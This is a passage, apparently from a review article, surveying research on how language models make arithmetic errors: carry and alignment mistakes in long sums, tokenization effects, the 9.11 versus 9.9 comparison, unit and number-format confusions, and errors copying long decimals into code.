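It is less clear whether the model uses this quantity to choose its digits. Wen and colleagues shifted the values in the last layer along a direction associated with a larger carry, and the output changed from 4 to 5. But the examples that defined this direction differed in both the carry and the digit the model was about to write, so the shift may just have pushed the model towards writing 5. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carry in another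 small model, Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carry there too, but of two methods for swapping it between sums, one produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 cases and the other never did. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

The experiments that looked inside models used short sums or small models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on much longer sums. They gave each model 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which did much better.

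The grading was lenient. A program removed the commas from the reply and looked for the string of digits closest to the true sum. If any string matched exactly, the reply counted as correct, even if the model then gave a different answer.

All six models without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. But a model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Two kinds of error were especially common, and at least a quarter of all answers contained one or both.

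The first is misalignment, in which the model adds the right numbers but shifts one of them sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is on the left, and the sum with a shift of one place is on the right:

```
  555555        5555550
+ 123456      +  123456
--------      ---------
  679011        5679006
```

The other is a close-carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The same sum allows both mistakes. In the hundreds, 5 + 4 and a carry make 10, and a model that misses the resulting carry writes 678011. In the thousands, 5 + 3 and a carry make 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 689011. When a model adds two numbers, these are the columns that put Φ within about 0.1 of 1, so the commercial models made errors where the account from Qwen3-4B predicts them.

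The misaligned total is more than eight times too large, but 678011 is wrong by only about 0.15%, so a user could miss the second error much more easily.

Bie and colleagues identified both kinds of error automatically. They counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the total that a shift of up to ten places would give. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times. They counted an error as a close carry if the first wrong digit from the left was off by one in the expected direction and was next to a column adding up to 9 or 10.

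| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that are misalignment or close carries | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to three (apparently) | 87.9% | Three places |
| GPT-4o | Up to three | 77.5% | Three places |
| GPT-5 | Up to three | 62.9% | Varies, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One (apparently) | 92.4% | One place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One (apparently) | 60.4% | One place |
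| Gemma 3 27B | One | 55.6% | One place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the numbers. The remaining errors included answers that were at least 50% too long, sometimes thousands of digits long, and some errors that fitted no category.

The six-digit rule makes these shares less informative about everyday sums. If a model shifts a three-digit number by one place, the total is too short to meet the rule, so Bie and colleagues would not have counted the error as misalignment. The shares apply mainly to long numbers, where most of the errors occurred.

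### How the grouping of digits affects accuracy

In five of the six models, the usual shift equals the number of digits in a full token. This suggests that they tend to lose their place by a whole token, as a person copying a table might skip a cell.

Tokenization also affected GPT-5, which was clearly more accurate on longer numbers when their length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a token of one or two digits. One plausible reason for the extra mistakes is that this short token gives all the earlier groups unusual place values, such as tens or ten thousands.

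The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. The Gemini and Gemma models, which apparently all use one token per digit, showed no such cycle. This is good evidence that the cycle comes from how numbers are split into tokens. That explanation also fits Singh and Strouse's earlier finding that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right.

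However, giving each digit its own token is not clearly better. Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. They suggest that longer tokens may help a model keep its place, as long as all the tokens are the same length.

### Two accounts of how errors grow

If a model has the same small chance of slipping at every close carry, longer sums will go wrong more often because they contain more of them. Bie and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. If a sum has n close carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is

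(1 − p)^n

For example, if p = 0.01 and n = 15, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99^15, or about 86%. About one column in five is a close carry, so a sum with 15 of them typically has 75 digits.

To test this, they selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they set p, the chance of a slip at each close carry, to match the overall error rate, then checked where the first slip occurred. If slips are independent, the chance that the first slip comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)^i. Gemma 3 27B followed this pattern closely. The other models followed it less closely, and several were less likely to slip at the last close carry. Because every sum had the same number of close carries, the test shows how slips are spread along a sum, but not how accuracy falls as sums get longer.

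Raju and Netrapalli (2026) measured that decline directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* and found that a simple formula of this type fitted badly. The version they tested assumes that the model is equally likely to fail at every token of the answer, whereas the formula in *AI-rithmetic* counts only close carries.

They propose a different explanation. At each step of a long sum, the model needs only a few digits, but its attention heads also pick up a little information from all the others. These small disturbances tend to push in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the length of the sum. The model writes a wrong digit only when the combined effect crosses a threshold. If the disturbance has q independent components, each following a normal distribution, the chance that it stays below the threshold is

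accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

In this formula, c is the length of the task and r is the level of noise. γ(s, x) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The number q can be read as the number of plausible wrong answers at a given step. Raju and Netrapalli fit q and r separately for each model and prompt.

When q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with independent slips in an invented example, with p = 0.01, one close carry for every five digits, and r chosen so that both formulas give 86% at 75 digits.

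| Digits in each number | Independent slips | Two-parameter formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 25 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 90% | 99% |
| 75 | 86% | 86% |
| 100 | 82% | 67% |

If slips are independent, even a five-digit sum carries some risk, and a test on long numbers gives some indication of how often short sums go wrong. Under the two-parameter formula, short sums are almost always correct and accuracy falls steeply as the numbers get longer, so such a test would reveal very little about errors in the short sums people do every day.

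The evidence does not settle which is right, partly because the experiments were so different. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with extended reasoning on, using about 200,000 prompts. Their eight tasks included ordinary and binary addition, multiplying 7,869 by numbers of different lengths, reversing a list, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. They counted all wrong answers, whatever the cause. Bie and colleagues asked for the answer alone and applied their formula only to close carries. Errors at close carries could well be independent while complete answers follow another curve, because complete answers are also affected by misalignment and other errors.

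The two-parameter formula fitted most of the tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula fitted when they used a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, which supports their explanation. But people rarely ask a chatbot to add this way, so the test where the formula failed is closer to normal use. The formula also overestimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists, which is a reason not to rely on it for short sums.

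### Multiplication

Multiplication involves larger carries than addition. When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1. A person working out 99 × 99 column by column on paper adds 81, 81 and a carried 8 in the tens column, which makes 170, and then carries 17 to the hundreds column.

In *Close enough?* (October 2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. They included every possible pair up to two-digit by two-digit, and random samples of the larger problems. Each prompt was just the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. The models could use at most ten tokens in their reply, so they had no room to write out any working.

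| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Multiplication accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of the products right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right for two digits times two and 0.8% for three digits times four. The smallest Qwen model had the highest score, so larger models were not always more accurate.

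Carries made multiplication problems harder, but the errors did not cluster near whole-number values of Φ as they had in addition. The noisy-carry account fit the errors less well than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this is because multiplication combines several partial products, so errors from different steps overlap.

The last column of the table also shows that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. If the model picked wrong digits at random, this would happen four times out of nine, or about 44% of the time. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, and a wrong answer from this model would be more likely to be 1,672 than 1,682. This would make sense if the model represented numbers with something like the clocks in addition, and read the clock that separates odd from even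 more reliably than the one for the exact digit.

The pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama, so it may be particular to the Qwen family. Bolton and colleagues note that Gemma and Llama may also have been too inaccurate to show it. Most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors in the leading digits of the largest products were off by one, as in addition.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. An answer that close would pass a rough check, but a shopper or bookkeeper may need the exact figure.

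### Everyday numbers

Most numbers in a household budget or a recipe have two to six digits. Bie and colleagues plotted accuracy against length but did not list the figures for these short sums. They say that current systems sometimes fail even on two- or three-digit numbers. Their experiment had only 100 sums of each length, too few to measure such rare errors precisely. A model that gets one sum in 100 wrong on average would have a 37% chance of answering all 100 correctly.

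Kantamneni and Tegmark tested small models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. On three-digit sums without carries, Baeumel and colleagues found 100% for both Llama 3 models, 99% for Olmo 2 7B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B. These scores are high partly because the sums needed no carrying. On six-digit sums, Dalton found that the final version of Olmo-3-7B often kept writing out its working without ever reaching an answer.

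These figures do not apply directly to chatbots at the end of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models tested in *AI-rithmetic*, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on their successors. The two most recent studies, Dalton's and the one on multiplication, both used small open models. Bie and colleagues found that bigger models generally added better, so current chatbots probably make fewer errors on short sums than those small models did. Measuring how many errors remain would take thousands of sums at each everyday length.

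## Decimal places, number formats and units

A number with all the right digits is still wrong if the decimal point is misplaced or the unit is incorrect. In the best-known mistake of this kind, chatbots chose the wrong number when comparing two decimals, a task that required no calculation.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In 2024 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, asked several chatbots which number is larger, 9.11 or 9.9. The right answer is 9.9, which equals 9.90. According to a summary on BestHub, GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose 9.11. Most of them made the mistake in both English and Chinese, but some rewordings, or putting the two numbers before the question, led to the right answer.

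The usual explanation is tokenization. A tokenizer that groups digits splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. Ni argues that the model then compares the last tokens and finds 11 larger than 9. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) also attributes the mistake largely to tokenization. Some models write out this kind of reasoning. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared 9.11 with 9.8 and concluded that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8.

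That example also counts against the explanation, because Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token. The model received two separate 1s, so the tokenizer cannot have joined them into 11. A smaller model built on Qwen, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got a similar question right in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025). It compared 8.11 with 8.9 by first rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. Each paper printed its example as an illustration, so the two show only that both outcomes occur.

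Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, provides stronger evidence that tokens are not the whole explanation. Sandoval asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, using three prompt layouts. The model was wrong every time in a "Q: … A:" layout, 95% of the time in its normal chat layout, and never in a plain layout that ended in "Answer:". Sandoval ran each layout 1,000 times, but at temperature 0, where repeats add little information. Still, the two numbers are the same in every layout, so how they split into tokens cannot explain the difference.

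Sandoval also tested four other pairs. In the question-and-answer layout, the model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25, but got 10.9 and 10.11 wrong. Llama's tokenizer should split 8.12 the same way as 9.11, into one digit, a point and a two-digit token.

Sandoval also copied the output of the attention heads in one layer from the plain layout into the question-and-answer layout. This corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong. The model could therefore compare these two numbers, but some layouts kept it from giving the right answer.

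A rival explanation is that 9.11 often comes after 9.9 in ordinary text. Version 9.11 of a program is later than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a book follows section 9.9, and Bible verses and September dates follow the same order. A model trained on such text might learn this order and apply it to decimals. That could explain why layout and wording matter, since they change what kind of text the question resembles. It is less clear why 8.12, which could also be a version or a verse, caused no trouble.

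Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, found the reverse mistake. Liang asked several newer models which number was bigger, and all of them answered correctly for decimals. But when Liang asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9, while Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11 but explained its choice as if the numbers were decimals. This small test, published on the blog of a company that sells evaluation software, shows that models can confuse the two systems, but not that version numbers caused the original mistake.

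The two explanations are compatible. A two-digit token may make it easier for a model to treat 11 as a whole number, which is the correct reading in version numbers. But the evidence from Qwen and Llama rules out the simplest token explanation, that the way a number is split into tokens determines the answer.

### Do current models still make this mistake?

Models released in 2026 appear to answer correctly when asked whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll on an AI company's website, all four models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, said no. In a second Opper poll, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite all chose 9.9 as the larger number. In several replies, the model rewrote 9.9 as 9.90 before comparing. Each model answered only once, and the question is now so well known that a right answer may not show how a model handles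 other decimals.

A closely related problem was still causing mistakes in 2025. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user reported testing four versions of GPT-5 on the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79.

| Version | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat model, without extended reasoning | 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 50 |
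| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 50 |

The chat model's score rose to about 45% when the user put the same text on one line instead of three. Another user found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The added zero doesn't change the value, but it gives both numbers two decimal places.

The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports a similar result for 10.9 = x + 10.11. GPT-5 answered −0.21 in one mode of Microsoft 365. In another mode, it ran a short program and got the correct answer, 0.79. The wrong answer is too low by exactly 1. If the model had read .9 as nine hundredths, it would have got 10.09 − 10.11 = −0.02. It may have worked out the decimal places correctly but treated 10.11 as the larger number, and so borrowed a 1 that it should not have.

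### Comparing different notations and units

Models compare two numbers less accurately when the numbers are in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² (570) or 580 is larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation, GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right and GPT-4.1 mini 92.1%. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Two of the weakest, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, almost always chose the second number, whether or not it was larger.

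The open models' internal values nevertheless contained information about which number was larger. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes to read the answer from these values, and the probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. As with Llama's answers about 9.11, this information did not determine the output. Further training on such questions raised the models' average score from 57% to 92%. The questions were artificial and used only positive powers of ten, so the results don't cover small numbers such as 3 × 10⁻³.

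Units pose a similar problem, because a larger number can stand for a smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how close two quantities are, they used

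M = log₁₀(r₁/r₂) + log₁₀(s₁/s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger if M is above zero. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so M is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

A person would probably convert both lengths to centimetres and compare 110 with 120. The models seem to rely more on two clues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the clues point in opposite directions and almost cancel out. Accuracy was high when M was far from zero and dropped sharply when M was near zero.

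The researchers also tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other when comparing metric lengths. In pairs where the larger length was at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while the two clues explained 76%. Changing the internal values associated with the clues shifted the model's answers in the expected direction, so the clues probably influence the answer.

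The models tended to be less accurate when comparing metric with imperial units than when comparing units within one system. Shoppers face close comparisons of this kind, such as between a 900-gram bag and a 2-pound (907-gram) bag. However, the models had to answer immediately and were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

### One problem written in six forms

Atta-Duncan tested whether the form of a number affects calculations as well as comparisons. A program generated 3,600 word problems from six templates, such as adding two volumes or finding the total length of several boards. It then rewrote some of the quantities in five ways, producing 1,000 new prompts for each:

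- decimals as fractions, such as 0.5 as 1/2
- decimals as percentages, such as 0.25 as 25%
- digits as words, such as 12 as "twelve"
- whole numbers in scientific notation, such as 8,230 as 8.23 × 10³
- quantities in a smaller unit, such as 2 metres as 200 centimetres.

Including the original problems, there were 8,600 prompts. The rewriting used exact conversion factors and never changed the right answer. In the unit problems, only the quantities changed, so a question might give lengths in centimetres and ask for the total in metres.

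The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each of the five systems that Atta-Duncan tested. The two Qwen3.5-9B entries are the same model, with its parameters compressed to about 4 bits each in one and 8 in the other.

| System | Original | Smaller unit | Fraction | Percentage | Words | Scientific notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 100 | 98.5 |
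| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9 | 69.9 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 |

Writing numbers as words caused almost no trouble. Fractions lowered the Qwen systems' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points and Mistral's by 9, compared with the same problems in decimals, but had no clear effect on GPT-OSS. Mistral scored only 91.4% on percentages because the problems themselves were harder for it; its score on the same problems with decimals was 91.6%.

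The largest effect by far came from changing the units for Mistral, which solved 98.0% of the 1,000 problems in their original units but only 69.9% after conversion. The other four systems scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the converted problems, so small open models do not generally fail at this task.

### Mistral's power-of-ten errors

Mistral got 301 of the converted problems wrong, and 265 of those answers were off by an exact power of ten. In one example from Atta-Duncan, the task is to find the combined length in metres of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long.

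Mistral correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, but then gave its final answer as 3,630 metres. A metre is 100 centimetres, so the right answer is 36.3 metres and Mistral's was 100 times too large. This is both a unit error and a power-of-ten error. A program that checked only whether the reply contained a number followed by a unit of length would have accepted the answer.

Atta-Duncan notes that the 265 errors are consistent with this mistake, in which the model works in the smaller unit and then attaches the name of the larger one. But that cannot explain all of them:

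| Wrong by a factor of | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 96 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 99 |

The conversions were between metres and centimetres, kilometres and metres, and litres and millilitres, with factors of 100 or 1,000. None has a factor of 10, so changing the unit without converting the number could account for at most 169 of the errors. In the other 96, the model may have converted the number but put the decimal point in the wrong place.

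The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of problem. Mistral got 98.0% right when it had to add two volumes and 93.5% when it had to subtract two distances. It got only 44.3% right when it had to find the total length of several equal pieces, as in the boards problem, and 61.0% when it had to find a fraction of a container's capacity. These last two kinds of problem accounted for 253 of the 265 power-of-ten errors, so the overall score of 69.9% depends heavily on how many problems of each kind the test included.

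Mistral may have done badly partly because its replies were so short. Half of its replies to the converted problems were 11 tokens or fewer, which left almost no room for working. The Qwen systems typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens and made hardly any unit errors. But the systems differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude that longer working would have fixed Mistral's answers.

### When the marking program is wrong

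In Atta-Duncan's first results for scientific notation, most of the apparent errors were correct answers that the marking program could not read. The initial scores were 1.7% for GPT-OSS, 0.5% for Mistral, and between 14.5% and 34.7% for the Qwen systems.

The prompt asked for a last line with a number and a unit but did not specify the number's format. The program accepted 14940 and the computer notation 1.494e4, but rejected the equivalent 1.494 × 10^4, the form most people learn at school. A model that received quantities in scientific notation often replied in the same notation and so lost the mark.

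Atta-Duncan then used a second program to convert such answers into a form the first could read. The second program also removed formatting marks such as asterisks and ignored whether the label before the answer was in capitals. This recovered between 638 and 991 correct answers per system and raised the scores to between 88.6% and 99.6%. It did not fix Mistral's unit errors, because the first program could already read "3630 meters".

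Even the corrected scores of the two Qwen3.5-9B systems partly reflect the test set-up. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 85 replies from one system and 110 from the other. Excluding these replies raises the scores from 90.2% to 98.6% and from 88.6% to 99.6%. A higher limit may improve the scores by less than this, since the model might have got some of the unfinished problems wrong.

The experiment shows that changing the form of a quantity can cause errors, but not how often this happens in everyday use. A program generated the problems from a few fixed patterns, while real questions are more varied and often less clear. Atta-Duncan tested only compressed versions of five open models. Extended reasoning was off for four of them and at its lowest setting for the fifth, GPT-OSS. The leading commercial chatbots might do much better.

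### Decimal commas and other number styles

Countries also write the same number differently. In the American and British style, 922,436.38 has a comma between groups of three digits and a point before the decimals. Much of continental Europe and Latin America reverses the two marks and writes 922.436,38. In that style, 4.359 means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine, but an American reader would take it as slightly more than four, an error of a factor of 1,000.

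In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six such styles with 336 calculations covering all four basic operations. The larger models they tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. When the models could reply in any style, most did only somewhat worse with unfamiliar styles than with plain numbers. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did badly with every style. Tests that required the answer in the same style as the question were harder.

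The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results, which estimates how much each style lowers the odds of a correct answer, separately from the effects of the operation and the length of the numbers. The last column of the table applies those estimates to a hypothetical case in which a language model gets 90% of answers right with the American style.

| Style | Share of formatted numbers in training text | Estimated accuracy |
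|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 90% |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 (India) | 9.5% | 70% |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 68% |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 48% |

Rarity in the training text does not fully explain these differences, because the apostrophe style is the rarest but not the hardest. Reddy and colleagues suggest that models often see groups of digits separated by points in settings that don't involve arithmetic, such as IP addresses. This resembles the version-number explanation for 9.11, and the researchers did not test it directly either.

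Showing a model two worked examples in the right style improved its performance by 20% to 60%. The study's estimates suggest that simply naming the separators roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the model had to reply in the same style, although the researchers call the effect of naming them negligible. Someone with a European invoice could tell the chatbot that the comma marks the decimals.

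They also wrote the calculations with digits from 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari (used for Hindi), in which 1729 is १७२९. Accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model. Reading the digits was not the main difficulty, since in a separate test all four larger models correctly converted every Devanagari number into ordinary digits and averaged between 77% and 92% across all the scripts.

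Mixing languages may have caused part of the difficulty. The prompts combined English instructions with digits in another script, and the answer had to use that script. Translating the operation word, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script helped considerably, and adding a list of matching digits helped most.

In these tests, the models had to answer without writing out their working or using a calculator. The researchers had also removed 109 calculations with very large numbers because every model failed them in a first trial, so the accuracy figures leave out the hardest cases.

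### An unexpected unit partway through

In longer calculations, a chatbot often continues from a figure already in the conversation. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested what happens when that figure is in an unexpected unit. They gave 13 models school-level word problems and the first steps of a solution, and asked them to finish. For each problem, they compared ordinary first steps with ones that switched to another unit.

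In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the task is to find his total time in hours. The ordinary solution steps give 240 minutes, and the altered steps give 14,400 seconds. Both are correct and equal four hours, but converting the seconds to hours requires dividing by 3,600 instead of 60.

On 100 problems, this change lowered the models' average accuracy from 94.8% to 86.2%. The researchers ran a separate test with a false sum in the first steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tests for some of the models.

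| Model | Ordinary steps | Unexpected unit | Ordinary steps | False sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 91 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 97 | 77 | 98 | 73 |
| Ministral 3B | 83 | 50 | 80 | 22 |
| Average of all 13 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 78.4 |

The false sums did more damage on average, mainly because the smallest models tended to continue from them. In one case, the steps contained 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash corrected a similar mistake, calling it a typo. With units, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that 10,800 seconds should have been 180 minutes, while GPT-4o mini once gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds when the question asked for minutes.

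Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the unexpected unit had a statistically significant effect on only two models, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 3B. Their significance test seems strict, though. On the same 100 problems, GPT-5.2 made one error with the ordinary steps and nine with the altered ones. In a standard paired test, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance is at most about 2%. A more serious problem is that many questions did not name a unit. An answer in seconds to "How long will it take?" may be correct, but the marking would have counted it as wrong. The true effect of the unit change is therefore probably smaller than the measured effect.

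Earlier mistakes can also affect a real conversation. In a follow-up to its equation test, UNU first got the correct answer, 0.79, from GPT-5. It then switched to GPT-4o, which answered −0.21. When it switched back to GPT-5 in the same conversation, GPT-5 also answered −0.21. This happened once and may have been chance, but it is what we would expect if GPT-5 had continued from the earlier wrong answer.

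Errors can also arise when a model and a program share the work of a conversion. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads values from graphs in physics papers and a program converts them to a standard form. One graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers wanted, so the conversion required a square root. Sometimes both the model and the program took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either way, the result was wrong by a factor of about 100 million, although the model had read the graph correctly.

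The researchers changed the instructions so that the model reports only the values on the graph and names the quantity they represent. The program then does the whole conversion, so the values are converted only once. For the same graph, this reduced the error to a factor of about 1.1. The model could still convert the values without being asked, so the program also checks whether their size is plausible for the quantity the model named.

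## Copying numbers

In the dark matter system, the program could convert only the values the model passed to it, so a miscopied value would have gone straight into the result. For conventional software, copying is the easiest part of a calculation. When someone copies a spreadsheet cell, the computer duplicates the stored bits, whatever they stand for.

A language model instead generates each digit, or group of digits, the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The right token usually gets by far the highest score because the model has information about the original, but nothing checks the finished copy against the original. This is how the Gemini model mentioned earlier could miscopy the result of its own program.

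In ordinary text, grammar and meaning help keep a copy accurate. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that a list of random decimals offers almost no such help, because a wrong digit does not clash with the digits around it. For example, if 4,718.36 is miscopied as 4,781.36, nothing about the new number shows that it is wrong.

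Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, studied copying errors by comparing the score a model gave each token it should have copied with the score of the highest-scoring alternative. In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens scored far above the alternative, and errors clustered where the two scores were almost equal. In some errors, the model produced a wrong token in the middle of a passage, while in others it copied correctly but continued past where it should have stopped.

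### Long decimals copied into code

Haque and colleagues gave 11 open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 random decimals and asked for a short Python program that contained all of them. The numbers had eight digits before the decimal point and 20 after it, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. In one prompt, they asked the model to give each number its own variable, and in another they also asked it to add the variables up. They ran each model 100 times on every combination of prompt and list length. A checking program then searched the output for each number as an exact string and counted a run as perfect only if it found them all.

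With 100 numbers, 909 of the 2,200 runs (41%) produced a perfect copy. All of these came from five models, which succeeded in 66.5% to 100% of their runs, while the other six never did. GPT-OSS 120B was perfect every time, copying about 560,000 digits without an error. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs produced a perfect copy.

Even a low error rate causes at least one mistake in many long lists, just as it does in long sums. Llama 3.3 70B correctly reproduced 99.67% of the numbers in the lists of 100. If its errors were independent, about 72% of its runs (0.9967^100) would be perfect, which is fairly close to the actual 66.5%.

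The failures on longer lists may have had less to do with copying. Haque and colleagues suspected a limit on output length, because the best runs on the longest list stopped at 260 to 270 numbers. They could not confirm this because they did not analyse the raw outputs, but their other figures also suggest such a limit. The table gives the largest number of decimals that some of the models copied in any run. The second column is derived from the model families.

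| Model | Digits per token | Perfect runs with 100 numbers | Most copied out of 300 | Most copied out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Up to three | 100% | 269 | 271 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Up to three | 99% | 265 | 259 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Up to three | 66.5% | 144 | 135 |
| Mistral Large 123B | One | 0% | 62 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | One | 0% | 56 | 60 |
| CodeLlama 34B | One | 0% | 238 | 54 |

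Most of these models stopped at nearly the same point whether the list had 300 numbers or 500, which is what a fixed output limit would produce. The stopping points also fit the way the models split numbers into tokens. Counting the decimal point, one of these numbers takes 29 tokens if each digit is a separate token, but only 11 if digits are grouped in threes or fewer. Sixty numbers at 29 tokens each (Mistral Large) come to 1,740 tokens, and 140 numbers at 11 tokens each (Llama 3.3) come to 1,540. Once the variable names are added, a limit of about 2,000 tokens would explain both stopping points. It would also explain why Mistral Large and Qwen3-Coder never completed even the shortest list, which would have taken them at least 2,900 tokens.

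A single limit cannot explain all the results, since the GPT-OSS models got further and CodeLlama once copied 238 numbers. Also, 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500 contained none of the expected numbers. Haque and colleagues think the models lost track of the task. The check counted rounded numbers as missing, so some models may only have rounded the decimals.

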